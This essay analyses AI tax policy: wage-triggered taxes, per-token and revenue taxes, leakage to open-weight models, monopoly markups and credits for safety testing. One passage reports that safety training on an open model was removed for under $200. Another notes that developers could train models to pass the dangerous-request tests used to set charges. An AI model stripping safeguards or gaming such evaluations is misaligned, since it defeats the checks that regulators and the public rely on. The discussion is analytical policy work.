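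Wage data arrive late, and AI that helps workers one year may replace them the next. Suppose the policy in the example is always a $10 tax or subsidy based on the previous year's conditions. It gains $50 million in a year when conditions stay the same and loses $150 million in a year when they switch, so it does good on average only if they switch less than one year in four. With a two-year lag, the limit falls to about one year in seven. Halving the tax or subsidy to $5, with a one-year lag, raises the limit to three years in eight. These calculations don't account for firms that have already reorganised around AI and may not hire people back when the tax takes effect.

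Wages also change for reasons unrelated to AI. American real wages fell in 2021 and 2022 because prices rose faster than pay, so a simple version of the rule would have taxed automation. In April 2020, average hourly pay jumped because the pandemic had put millions of low-paid people out of work, so the same rule would have subsidised automation during mass unemployment.

AI could produce the same misleading signal. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite early signs that AI mainly affects entry-level workers. If those workers lose their jobs, the average pay of those who remain goes up. Real wages also rise in most years as productivity grows, so if AI halved wage growth, wages would still rise and the rule would lead to a subsidy. The independent body would therefore have to estimate what wages would have been without AI, and economists are likely to dispute that estimate.

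Comparing the wages of different groups of workers would remove some of the noise. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find that a government should start taxing AI when AI has lowered cognitive workers' wages, relative to manual workers', enough that cognitive workers begin to consider manual jobs. Inflation affects both groups' wages, so it has little effect on the comparison. A government using this trigger would miss a fall in wages that hit both groups equally.

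*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) suggests watching several indicators, including rapid AI investment, concentrated gains in share prices, weak growth in labour income and a falling labour share. When these appear together, a surcharge on large firms' income from AI would fund rebates to the workers most exposed to it. A burst of inflation alone would be less likely to trigger this policy than a policy based only on real wages. However, tax inspectors would have to work out how much of each firm's income comes from AI.

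## A tax on API tokens when some models escape it and sellers set prices

A sales tax on AI use, such as the one Choi and Connell suggest, has to be charged on something measurable. AI companies already bill business customers by the token, so several politicians, investors and researchers want to tax tokens, or the money that customers pay for them. Some models would escape such a tax, and the companies that sell the rest may charge far more than the service costs them. Each is usually a reason to set the tax lower than the harm from AI, which is the level that textbooks recommend.

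### The proposals

The most detailed plan is in *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. AI companies would pay a percentage of what they bill for tokens, and those with revenue below a threshold would pay nothing. The country where the customer is located would collect the tax, wherever the data centre is, so countries with no AI companies would also receive revenue. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt.

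Exempting registered businesses follows the rule against taxing inputs, but it undermines Irwin and colleagues' aim of removing AI's tax advantage over workers, because the buyers who choose between AI and workers are mostly businesses. The exemption would also weaken a corrective tax, because a fraud ring that buys tokens through a registered company does as much harm as one that uses a consumer app.

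The investor Mark Cuban would instead charge a fixed tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, Digital Today reports. Commercial providers would pay it, while open-source models and models people run on their own devices would be exempt. He thinks the tax could raise $10 billion a year, according to TodayOnChain's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. At 50 cents per million, that would require 20 quadrillion taxed tokens a year.

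Representative Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which is before Congress, would tax tokens. A developer would pay either 2 per cent of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services, whichever is larger, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Both rates would rise when unemployment goes above 5 per cent. Casar told the *New York Times*, in an interview reprinted as MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), that he included both calculations so that companies could not avoid the tax by redefining a token.

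Because the revenue rate is higher, the token calculation matters only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its revenue. A company that sells all its tokens at market prices would pay 3 per cent of revenue. The token calculation would mainly affect companies that give away a lot of tokens.

Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3 per cent levy on revenue from model use, and that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of DuckDuckGo, says his company would be willing to pay a 10 per cent tax on its tokens.

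The British think tank IPPR wants countries to introduce a token tax together. IPPR's *Taxing times* argues that the tax would require consistent auditing of AI companies, and so probably international cooperation. In a passage that The National quotes, IPPR says that if Britain acted alone, its firms would pay a tax that their foreign rivals did not, and Britain would have to ask foreign AI companies to accept continuous audits to raise revenue for Britain.

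All of these plans aim to raise money or slow job losses, and none bases its rate on an estimate of the harm a token causes.

### What a token measures

Companies that sell tokens can easily count them. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how Anthropic's billing system separates new input from text it has already stored and reports how much of the output was internal reasoning. OpenAI publishes a rate for each kind of token. A tax authority could start from these companies' invoices.

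Token counts are not comparable across models, however. Each model has a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and two tokenizers can cut the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. The number also varies between languages. Some models also write far more than others to do the same job. As the National Law Review points out, a business's tax would then depend heavily on which model it used, whatever the value of the work.

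Prices differ even more. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives a hypothetical price list within the range of commercial prices in September 2026. The table applies two of the proposed taxes to these prices.

| Type of token | Price per million | A 50-cent charge, as a share of the price | A 3 per cent tax, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, output | $30.00 | 1.7% | 90 cents |
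| Frontier model, input | $5.00 | 10% | 15 cents |
| Mid-tier model, output | $12.00 | 4.2% | 36 cents |
| Mid-tier model, input | $2.00 | 25% | 6 cents |
| Small model, output | $1.20 | 42% | 3.6 cents |
| Small model, input | $0.20 | 250% | 0.6 cents |

A fixed charge raises the price of small models by a larger proportion than the price of frontier models. On this list, an input token for a frontier model costs 25 times as much as one for a small model before the 50-cent charge, and about 8 times as much after it. If frontier models are more dangerous, the charge shifts customers toward the more dangerous models.

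A percentage tax leaves these ratios unchanged and avoids the tokenizer problem, because the authority taxes the bill rather than the token count. But the tax then rises and falls with the price, even if the harm does not. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites figures from the corporate spending platform Ramp showing that American businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down from $1.15 in March. A 3 per cent tax would have fallen from about 3.5 cents to 2 cents per million tokens in those six months, although the harm those tokens could do had not changed.

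Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a compute tax partly because it is more stable. If a developer halves the operations needed for 1,000 tokens, a tax on operations halves, while a fixed tax per token would not change. But they propose a percentage of the bill, so their tax also falls if the developer passes on the savings through lower prices.

Companies may also stop charging by the token. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference she would like business customers to pay only for completed work. A tax on revenue would still work after that change, but a tax per token would require a token count that no longer appeared on the customer's bill.

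### Who checks the count

A company that owes tax on its tokens has a reason to underreport them. It could also claim to have used a cheaper model than it did, or leave out reasoning tokens that customers never see. To prevent this, Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running the model carry out a three-stage audit.

The cloud company would first compare the reported tokens with its own usage logs. If that didn't settle the count, it would charge a standard amount based on average use for that type of model. Norway has long taxed oil in a similar way, using an official price instead of the price a company reports. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generates its output. Irwin and colleagues say that nobody has yet made the first two stages work reliably, so for now a government would have to go straight to the audit, which developers will resist because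 it exposes their trade secrets.

The choice of auditor is also questionable. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and both, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power and resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. A shareholder that earns a commission on each sale is not well placed to report that its partner has underpaid tax. A tax on revenue needs less new auditing, because companies already have to produce audited accounts.

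### Which models escape

Open-weight models can be taxed too. Many customers buy access to them by the token from hosting companies, which could collect the tax as easily as OpenAI could. Cuban's plan would exempt open-source models by choice. It would be harder to tax firms that run a model on their own machines and customers who buy from a foreign host that ignores the tax.

For firms that host their own models, Irwin and colleagues suggest researching an international register of advanced chips and hardware that reports how its owner uses it. Casar's bill would tax a company that deploys an open-weight model only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Tax inspectors would therefore have to establish why a company had adopted a model. A start-up that never employed anyone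 to do the work might owe nothing, and criminals would not declare their use of a model.

Customers have a strong financial reason to leave closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open-source models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI providers. In that study, closed models still handled about 80 per cent of tokens between May and September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against 23 cents for open models, although open models reached about 90 per cent of their performance.

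Customers had reasons to turn down a saving of $1.63 per million tokens. The last 10 per cent of performance may matter a great deal for difficult work, and chat histories and personal settings are hard to move. A customer who chooses an open model must also choose a host. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* that the same model can vary sharply in quality between hosts. One host's version answered knowledge questions almost normally but failed badly at multi-step reasoning.

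These obstacles seem to be getting weaker, at least for software developers. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories had only 23 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, though their total use was still growing. But few ordinary businesses use open-source or Chinese models. According to Roytburg, only 3.6 per cent of the firms on Ramp do. When these firms want to save money, many move to a cheaper closed model, which a token tax would still cover.

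### From switching to leakage

None of these figures measures leakage. Leakage depends only on what customers do after they leave, so it can be high even if very few leave. Someone who gives up a closed model over a small tax cares about price, and so might want a model that is 90 per cent cheaper.

Other evidence on how easily users switch models is mixed. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that many apps use several models at once, so their developers can redirect some requests without much work. He also found that some new models mainly take customers from rivals, while others mainly attract new ones. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms still do most of their work with a single model.

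A crude estimate of leakage assumes that lost use spreads across models in the same proportions as existing use. If the 3.6 per cent of firms on Ramp represents the open and Chinese share of business use, leakage among businesses is about 0.04. On OpenRouter, where 77 per cent of traffic goes to models other than the four laboratories' closed ones, it is about 0.77. Both figures are unreliable, because the first counts firms rather than tokens and the second includes some models that would pay the tax.

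In the two-service example, the best tax was the damage from the taxed service minus leakage times the damage from the untaxed one. If the taxed model does $1 of damage per million tokens and sellers charge only what the service costs them, this range of leakage gives the following taxes.

| Damage from the untaxed model | Leakage of 0.04 | Leakage of 0.4 | Leakage of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.98 | $0.80 | $0.62 |
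| $1.00 | $0.96 | $0.60 | $0.23 |
| $3.00 | $0.88 | subsidy of $0.20 | subsidy of $1.31 |

If closed models and untaxed models are equally harmful, taxing the closed ones is still worthwhile across the whole range considered, though the best rate could be as low as a quarter of the damage. A tax stops being worthwhile only when leakage to untaxed models is fairly high and those models are much more harmful.

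Downloadable models may be more harmful than hosted ones, because a developer that hosts its own model can screen requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. It loses these controls once someone downloads the parameters. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much, since users can undo this with further training. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues reported that they had removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities.

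But most people who switch to a cheaper model are summarising documents or writing code, and they do no more harm than before. A less capable model is also less useful for difficult crimes. Nobody has measured the average damage per token from either kind of model, so the $3 row is a possibility rather than an estimate.

Leakage will probably grow with time. A firm that needs six months to move its software won't respond to a tax in the first month, and once it has moved, it may not come back when the tax is repealed. Leakage can also exceed 1 if the open model needs more tokens than the closed one for the same work. If it needs twice as many, leakage reaches 1 when half of the lost work moves to it, because each million tokens lost from the closed model then adds a million to the open one.

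### Why a token price does little to stop criminals

Gordon and Patel object that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike. The objection is even stronger for malicious uses, because a criminal may make thousands of dollars from a few dollars' worth of tokens. The weighted-average formula for compute gives no weight to harmful users who would pay the tax and carry on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers buy a million units of a model, each of a million tokens. Hackers use 1,000 of these units to break into computers, doing $1,000 of damage with each. The average damage is $1 per unit, so a policymaker might think $1 is the right tax. At that rate, honest customers cut their use by a tenth, or 99,900 units, and lose about $50,000. The hackers give up one unit, which saves their victims $1,000, so the tax leaves society about $49,000 worse off.

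By the formula, the best uniform tax is one cent per unit. It would produce a total gain of about $5, compared with $1 million of damage.

Restricting access works better here. A developer can leave the ordinary model open to everyone and offer more dangerous abilities only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI took a similar step in 2025, when it began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its advanced models through the API.

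Suppose that only 2 per cent of honest use needs the hacking ability, that checks cost those customers $2 a unit, and that the checks stop 80 per cent of the malicious use. Honest customers lose about $40,000 and victims avoid $800,000 in losses. But hackers can get around restrictions too, by using open-weight models. If half of those who fail the check do the same damage that way, the net gain falls from $760,000 to $360,000. The gain disappears only if 95 per cent of them do so, which is likely once open models are as good at hacking as the restricted one.

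The method suits abilities that few honest people need, such as finding flaws in other people's software. It does much less to prevent scam emails, because office workers and swindlers both need a model that writes polite, convincing messages. For such harms, monitoring accounts and prosecuting offenders are probably more useful than a price or an identity check.

### When the seller already charges too much

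The analysis so far assumes that sellers charge only what the service costs them. James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that a corrective tax can do harm when sellers charge more than that. A monopolist keeps its price up by selling less. If the product is harmful, the high price already prevents some of the sales the tax is meant to prevent, so adding the full tax may reduce sales too far.

Suppose a monopolist can sell q units at a price of P = 10 − q dollars. Each unit costs $2 to supply and does $3 of damage, so the best price is $5, at which customers buy 5 units. The monopolist instead charges $6 and sells 4 units. To sell one more unit, it must lower the price of all the others, so its extra revenue is only 10 − 2q dollars, which falls to its $2 cost at 4 units.

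| Policy | Price | Units sold | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $6.00 | 4 | $12.00 |
| Textbook tax of $3 | $7.50 | 2.5 | $9.375 |
| Subsidy of $2 | $5.00 | 5 | $12.50 |

Welfare here is what the units are worth to customers, minus the cost of supplying them and the damage they do. With no tax, 4 units are worth $32 to customers, cost $8 to supply and do $12 of damage, so welfare is $12. The textbook tax prevents $4.50 of damage but destroys $7.125 of value to customers and the seller.

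Andy Barnett worked out the general rule in 1980. When each unit does a fixed amount of damage, the best tax on a monopolist is

t* = d − P ÷ ε

where d is the damage per unit and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. A monopolist that maximises its profit sets its price above its cost, including any tax, by exactly P ÷ ε. The best tax is therefore the damage minus the markup, as for electricity, with the markup measured at the price the tax leads to. In the example, the subsidy brings the seller's cost down to zero and the price to $5, so the markup is $5 and the best tax is 3 − 5, or −$2.

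It is easier to check whether any tax is worthwhile, because that depends only on whether the damage exceeds the current markup. The untaxed monopolist's markup was $4 and the damage was $3, so no tax was worthwhile. If the damage had been $6, the best tax would have been $4, still below the textbook tax of $6.

Few governments would pay the subsidy, and those that refused would lose little. It costs the treasury $10 for a welfare gain of 50 cents, so it isn't worth paying if raising each dollar of revenue wastes more than 5 cents elsewhere in the economy. The practical choice for a product like this one is to leave it untaxed. Competition policy would deal with the markup more directly, and if it succeeded, the government could charge the full $3 tax.

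### How large the markups are

Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale provides unusually good evidence of its margins. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, compared with 12 cents a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing reduce these figures to 66 cents and 2 cents.

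Businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic about 90 cents per million tokens in September. If the company's overall margin applies to these sales, its markup was between 59 and 77 cents per million tokens. A tax on its tokens would then be worth having only if a million tokens caused more harm than the markup. In early 2025, when Anthropic charged little more than its costs, a tax equal to the full harm would have been about right.

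Estimates of demand agree with these margins fairly well. Demirer and colleagues find that a 1 per cent rise in price reduces use by slightly more than 1 per cent in the short run. By Barnett's formula, the same rise would reduce use by 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.2 per cent, for a monopolist that keeps 85 per cent of its price. The agreement may be partly luck, because Anthropic, unlike a monopolist, has rivals, and the demand data are from 2025.

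*State of AI* (2026) suggests a much weaker response, in which a 10 per cent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. But that figure comes from comparing different models. Expensive models tend to be better, so people use them a lot despite the price, and this hides how customers would react if one model's price changed. A company whose customers responded so little could raise its price, lose almost no sales and make far more money.

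How strongly use responds to price matters for the size of the tax. If sellers passed on all of Cuban's 50-cent tax, the average business price would rise from 68 cents to $1.18. With a constant price elasticity of 1.1, use would fall by about 45 per cent. The 3 per cent tax in Casar's bill would reduce use by about 3 per cent.

Casar's tax might have even less effect than that, because sellers with large margins raise prices less under a tax on revenue than under a fixed charge per unit. A tax on revenue takes a share of the extra money from a higher price, which makes raising the price less attractive. In the monopoly example, a 3 per cent tax on revenue raises about 72 cents and pushes the price up by 3 cents. A fixed charge per unit that raised the same revenue would push it up by 9 cents. So a government that mainly wants money from companies with market power should prefer a percentage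 of revenue, but it should not expect that tax to change how much AI people use.

The accounts may overstate the markup that matters for the tax, possibly by a lot. Anthropic says its customers want more computing power than it has. While that is true, serving one customer means turning away another, so the real cost of a token includes what the other customer would have paid, which the accounts leave out. During such a shortage, a tax would also do little to reduce total use, just as a compute tax would do little in a year when chipmakers sell everything they can make.

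Markups also pay for research. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year, despite its first quarterly operating profit. A markup over serving cost therefore does not prove that the company makes excessive profits. The markup still discourages use today, which is what matters in setting a tax per token. But a government that taxed the markup away would also have to consider which models the company would no longer develop.

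One tax rate won't suit every seller, either. On Ramp, OpenAI's average price is 48 cents per million tokens, just over half of Anthropic's. Ramp's economist told Roytburg that Anthropic probably has some power over its prices but that its advantage is shrinking. If competition keeps reducing markups, the best tax will rise towards the textbook tax.

### Tokens sold below cost

Customers pay too little for some uses of AI. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent up to $640 million on free access to Claude in the first half of 2026. Individual subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so until they reach a usage limit, one more request costs them nothing. So even a highly profitable company can give away tokens at the margin.

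When a seller charges less than cost, the best tax is the damage plus the amount by which the price falls below cost, as with underpriced electricity. Suppose the seller in the monopoly example charged only $1, perhaps to win customers from a rival. Customers would buy 9 units and welfare would be $4.50. The best tax would be $4, or $3 for the damage plus $1 for the undercharging, and would raise welfare to $12.50. The textbook tax of $3 would raise it almost as much, to $12.

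These figures are for a seller that adds the whole tax to its price. A company that is willing to lose money on every sale to gain customers may well pay the tax itself, and then use doesn't change until the money runs out.

A 3 per cent tax on revenue collects nothing from free use. The token calculation in Casar's bill has an advantage here, because it values tokens at the market price even if the customer paid less. But it would raise a company's tax only if the company gave away a lot. A company with $100 million of sales would have to give away tokens worth more than $50 million.

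Outsiders cannot easily tell which AI services are underpriced. OpenAI has cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 per cent, and Roytburg describes a price war among Chinese AI companies. Prices could be falling because companies are selling at a loss or because their costs are falling. To tell which, a tax authority would need to know what each company spends to serve each model. That may be hard to work out for a company like Anthropic, which treats its computing power as a single pool shared by all its work.

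### Both constraints at once

Market power and leakage can be combined in one condition. If the untaxed service sells at cost, a small tax on the taxed service does good only when

dA − L × dB > pA − cA

where pA and cA are the price and serving cost of the taxed service. Take $1 of damage from each service and leakage of 0.4. The left side is 60 cents, which is close to the bottom of Anthropic's estimated markup of 59 to 77 cents. With these numbers, either constraint alone would still leave room for a tax, and together they leave practically none.

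Meredith Fowlie, Mar Reguant and Stephen Ryan studied an industry with both problems in a 2016 article on carbon pricing in American cement. Making cement releases a lot of carbon dioxide. Cement is heavy and expensive to move over land, so a few producers dominate each regional market. But it can also be imported by ship, and foreign producers would not pay an American carbon price.

They modeled cement firms that decide whether to enter a market, how much capacity to build and when to close, and then compete over how much to sell. This let them follow the effects of a carbon price over many years, including plant closures that leave the surviving firms with more market power. They compared ordinary carbon pricing with versions that gave producers a rebate for each ton of cement they made, or that also charged for the carbon in imports.

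A carbon price equal to the full damage from emissions reduced welfare, because the harm from less competition and from emissions moving abroad outweighed the benefit of lower emissions at home. Versions designed to limit these two problems increased welfare when the damage from carbon was high.

A rebate based on output works like giving power stations free permits in proportion to the electricity they generate. It cancels much of the price rise but keeps the incentive to pollute less, as long as the rebate per unit of output doesn't depend on the producer's own pollution.

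To see this in the monopoly example, suppose the seller can add a safeguard that costs $1 a unit and cuts the damage per unit from $3 to $1. Without a tax, the seller doesn't add it. If the government taxes the seller for the damage it does, the seller adds the safeguard, since spending $1 saves $2 of tax. Its cost per unit, including the tax, rises to $4, it sells 3 units at $7, and welfare increases from $12 to $13.50.

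Suppose the government also pays back $1 for every unit sold. The seller keeps the safeguard and sells 3.5 units at $6.50, and welfare rises to about $14.88. The rebate equals the tax revenue, so the treasury breaks even. The price rises by 50 cents instead of $1, so fewer customers have a reason to switch to an untaxed rival.

A rebate per token would cancel a tax per token, so the tax has to vary with how harmful each model's tokens are. A carbon tax can rely on records of the fuel and limestone that a plant uses, but no such records exist for the fraud or hacking that a model assists. A government might charge developers according to how often a model helps with dangerous requests in tests, though a developer could then train its model to do well on those particular requests.

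## Lowering or raising the price of safety testing

A charge based on test results would change how safe models are as well as how much people use them. The calculations so far have mostly treated the harm per unit as fixed, but a developer can reduce it by testing for dangerous behaviour before release and fixing what it finds. Governments can make that work cheaper or more expensive, but they usually cannot tax the harm itself because nobody can measure the damage a model does.

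### What testing costs

Automated tests can be cheap. Researchers at Princeton reported in 2025 that they had tested nine models on nine benchmarks, with more than 21,000 runs, for about $40,000. Tests for dangerous abilities cost more because they need specialists. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe GPT-4 before its release in 2023. If each expert cost $500,000 a year, 50 of them working for two months would cost about $4.2 million.

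Delay is probably the largest cost of safety testing. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. If a new model raised that by a tenth, each extra week of testing would delay about $63 million of sales, and a rival might take some of them permanently. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI, which had allowed six months for testing GPT-4, was giving some testers only days.

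Safety testing also uses chips that could serve customers. When a company doesn't have enough computing power to meet demand, an hour of testing costs it whatever a customer would have paid for that hour. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a proposal from a Washington advocacy group, notes that OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to a new safety team in 2023 and disbanded the team less than a year later. One of the team's leaders wrote on resigning that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

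Developers rarely publish their testing budgets. *Racing to Safety*, by the legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, estimates that the industry spends tens to hundreds of times as much on making AI more powerful as on making it safe. That ratio doesn't prove that developers spend too little on safety, since a good test may cost less than a good model. The case for intervening depends on who benefits from the testing.

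### Who gains from a test

Most of the people a safety test protects are not the developer's customers. A developer will skip a $10 million test that would prevent $30 million of fraud if only $4 million of that loss would fall on the developer, through lawsuits and lost business.

Safety findings also spread to other developers. Suppose five developers would each save $3 million by knowing about a flaw that costs $10 million to find. Together they would save $15 million, but none would pay $10 million alone, and each would rather wait for another to publish.

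Developers may test too little even when only paying customers are at risk. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. A safer model saves the agencies money, so they will pay more for it, but they negotiate the fee after the supplier has done the safety work. If the supplier gets only half of the gain, it won't spend more than $50 on an improvement worth $100 to the agencies. The shortfall is worse when the supplier charges by the token, because a token fee also raises the agencies' costs and reduces their sales.

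Competition has the opposite effect on the agencies, because part of what an agency gains from a safer chatbot is business taken from its rivals. Agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. Tsoy covers everyday errors rather than catastrophes, and the main model leaves out harm to consumers, so the true shortfall is probably larger.

### Choosing how much to sell and how much to test

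Let V(q) be what q units of a model are worth after running costs, T the spending on testing, and h(T) the harm each unit does to outsiders. Welfare is then

W = V(q) − T − h(T) × q

The developer should sell units until the last one is worth no more than the harm it does, and spend on testing until the last dollar prevents only a dollar of harm across all q units. If the government charges the developer h(T) per unit, the developer's profit equals W, so it makes both choices correctly. This assumes that the developer captures the model's whole value.

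In an invented example, the first unit is worth $10 more than it costs to run, and each further unit is worth 10 cents less than the one before. With no tax, the developer sells 100 units. Each unit does $4 of harm if the model is untested. A $100 round of testing, with the repairs that follow, cuts the harm to $2 per unit.

| Policy | Does the developer test? | Units sold | Harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
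| None | No | 100 | $400 | $100 |
| Flat tax of $4 a unit | No | 60 | $240 | $180 |
| Free testing, no tax | Yes | 100 | $200 | $200 |
| Tax equal to measured harm | Yes | 80 | $160 | $220 |

The flat tax reduces sales but gives the developer no reason to test, because it owes the same tax whether or not it tests. Every token tax that politicians are now considering has this defect. Free testing makes the model safer but leaves sales too high, because each of the last 20 units still does $2 of harm, which is more than the unit is worth to customers. A tax that falls with measured risk both reduces sales and gives the developer a reason to test.

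A flat tax can even stop testing that a developer would have done anyway. Suppose an untested model also costs the developer $1.20 a unit in refunds and complaints. With no tax, the developer earns $400 if it tests and about $387 if it doesn't, so it tests. With the $4 flat tax, it would earn $80 with testing and about $115 without, so it stops testing. This happens because the developer sells fewer units under the tax, which raises the cost per unit of the $100 test.

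### When cheaper testing increases harm

In that example, testing didn't change how much people used the model. In practice it may increase use, because a passed test may reassure buyers or a regulator may require one before launch. Suppose a subsidised test cuts harm from $2 to $1.60 a unit, but deployment rises from 100 units to 130. Total harm rises from $200 to $208. If developers and customers gain $15 from the extra use and the testing takes $10 of real resources, welfare falls by $3 (15 − 10 − 8 = −3). If deployment had stayed at 100 units, harm would have fallen by $40 and the same test would have raised welfare by $30.

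Harm rises only if deployment grows by more than a quarter, which would be a large reaction to a test result. Evidence from cars suggests that such reactions are usually smaller. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat belts saved lives, with little sign of riskier driving, although Sam Peltzman had argued in 1975 that safety devices led Americans to drive more dangerously, cancelling the benefit.

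Lowering the price of a test is more likely to increase deployment by a large amount when a model can't launch without the test, because deployment then starts from zero. Suppose a compulsory test costs $8 million, and the model would bring its developer and customers $6 million but do $5 million of harm even after passing. If the developer has to pay for the test, it abandons the model. If the government pays, the developer launches the model and society loses $7 million ($6 million in benefits minus $5 million in harm and $8 million for the test).

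Testing can also reduce deployment. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue that regulators should be able to require trials before approving a model. They cite Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos to a restricted group in April 2026 as an example of such a trial. Whether a testing subsidy backfires therefore depends partly on whether bad results can stop a release.

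### Tax credits for safety work

Americans for Responsible Innovation propose a 25 per cent tax credit for security and safety research. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings with sensitive details removed, and maintain a public safety policy. The credit would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reports that the group lobbied Republicans to put the credit in that year's tax bill.

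Companies may get less than the word "credit" suggests. In a worked example from the same group, $40 million of spending makes $10 million of income exempt from tax. At the 21 per cent corporate rate, the exemption is worth $2.1 million, while a true 25 per cent credit would be worth $10 million. A company with no taxable profit would get nothing that year from either the exemption or the credit, unless the government paid the credit in cash. Anthropic made an operating loss in the first half of 2026.

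Requiring companies to spend more than they did last year stops them from collecting the credit without increasing their spending, but it creates other problems. If the 25 percent credit covers all safety spending once a company passes the threshold, a company that raises its budget from $40 million to $44 million receives $11 million for $4 million of new work. If the credit covers only the increase, an extra dollar spent this year earns 25 cents but raises next year's threshold by a dollar. A company that expects to qualify again next year can therefore expect to lose the 25 cents then, so it gains only about a cent of interest.

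Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, whose plan is broader, argue that the White House's view of AI as a race against China has ruled out most regulations that would slow American developers. A tax credit can make safety research profitable without making research on more powerful models unprofitable. It may also be easier to pass, since Faivre and Cen note that Congress can enact major tax bills by simple majority.

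A 2025 draft proposes a tax credit for alignment research, adversarial testing, tools for understanding how models reach their decisions, and staff training in secure design, according to a review by Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron. The credit is modeled on the Orphan Drug Tax Credit, which Congress created in 1983 to cover half the cost of clinical trials for rare diseases and cut to a quarter in 2017. The draft also suggests faster write-offs, but these would add little for equipment and software that companies can already deduct immediately.

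In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Arbel (2025) also proposes an AI Reliability Credit for buyers of AI products that meet recognised safety standards. Like a testing subsidy, this credit could raise total harm by increasing sales. If a certified product does $1.60 of harm per unit and an uncertified one does $2, ten extra certified sales add $16 of harm, so total harm falls only if more than eight of them replace uncertified sales.

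Under the plan, a company whose AI caused a serious safety failure would have to repay earlier tax benefits, a penalty called recapture. Companies would also pay surcharges for preventable risks, such as releasing a system that foreseeably harms critical infrastructure. The money would fund independent safety research and better benchmarks.

Recapture on its own is a weak incentive. A company that has claimed $10 million in credits might be able to reduce its chance of a $500 million accident by ten percentage points. That reduction would be worth $50 million to society, but recapture would make it worth only $1 million to the company. Recapture also has no effect on developers that never claimed the credit, and it gives those that did a new reason to hide accidents. Most of the deterrence would therefore have to come from the surcharges, which are harder to pass than a credit. If the surcharges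 worked well, they would also raise little money for research.

A tax credit for safety testing could exclude the tests it was most meant to encourage if it copied the existing research credit's rule for rented computers. That rule depends on whether other people use the same machine. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* argues that it is a poor fit for cloud computing. Companies may need dedicated capacity for security, especially when they are testing a dangerous model.

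A credit also doesn't shorten the delay from testing. It saves $2.5 million on a $10 million test, while a week's delay might postpone $63 million of Anthropic's sales. A developer may value evaluators who can start quickly more than a discount.

### Free evaluation, fees and compulsory audits

A government can provide the evaluators itself. Britain's AI Security Institute, with a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, tests leading developers' models at public expense. This lowers the price of testing for developers and, unlike a tax credit, helps companies that make no profit. The institute's staff can also apply what they learn from one developer's model to the next.

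This help may replace some private safety work. In Tsoy's economic model, firms that use a supplier's AI model do less safety work when the supplier does more. As long as the firms still do some, subsidising the supplier to do more leaves the product exactly as safe as before. To make the product safer, the government has to subsidise the firms instead, or make the supplier's model so safe that the firms stop their own safety work. Real firms are unlikely to adjust so precisely, but the result is a reason to measure the safety of the finished product rather than one company's safety work.

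Fees raise the price of safety testing. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application that contains clinical data. A fee for a voluntary AI test would discourage developers from testing. If the test were compulsory, the fee would work as a charge for launching a model, and it would mainly deter small developers because it is the same for a model with a thousand users as for one with a billion. A levy on AI revenue would avoid both effects, because it could fund the tests without making any single test more expensive. This is one version of the funding role that Faivre and Cen see for AI taxes.

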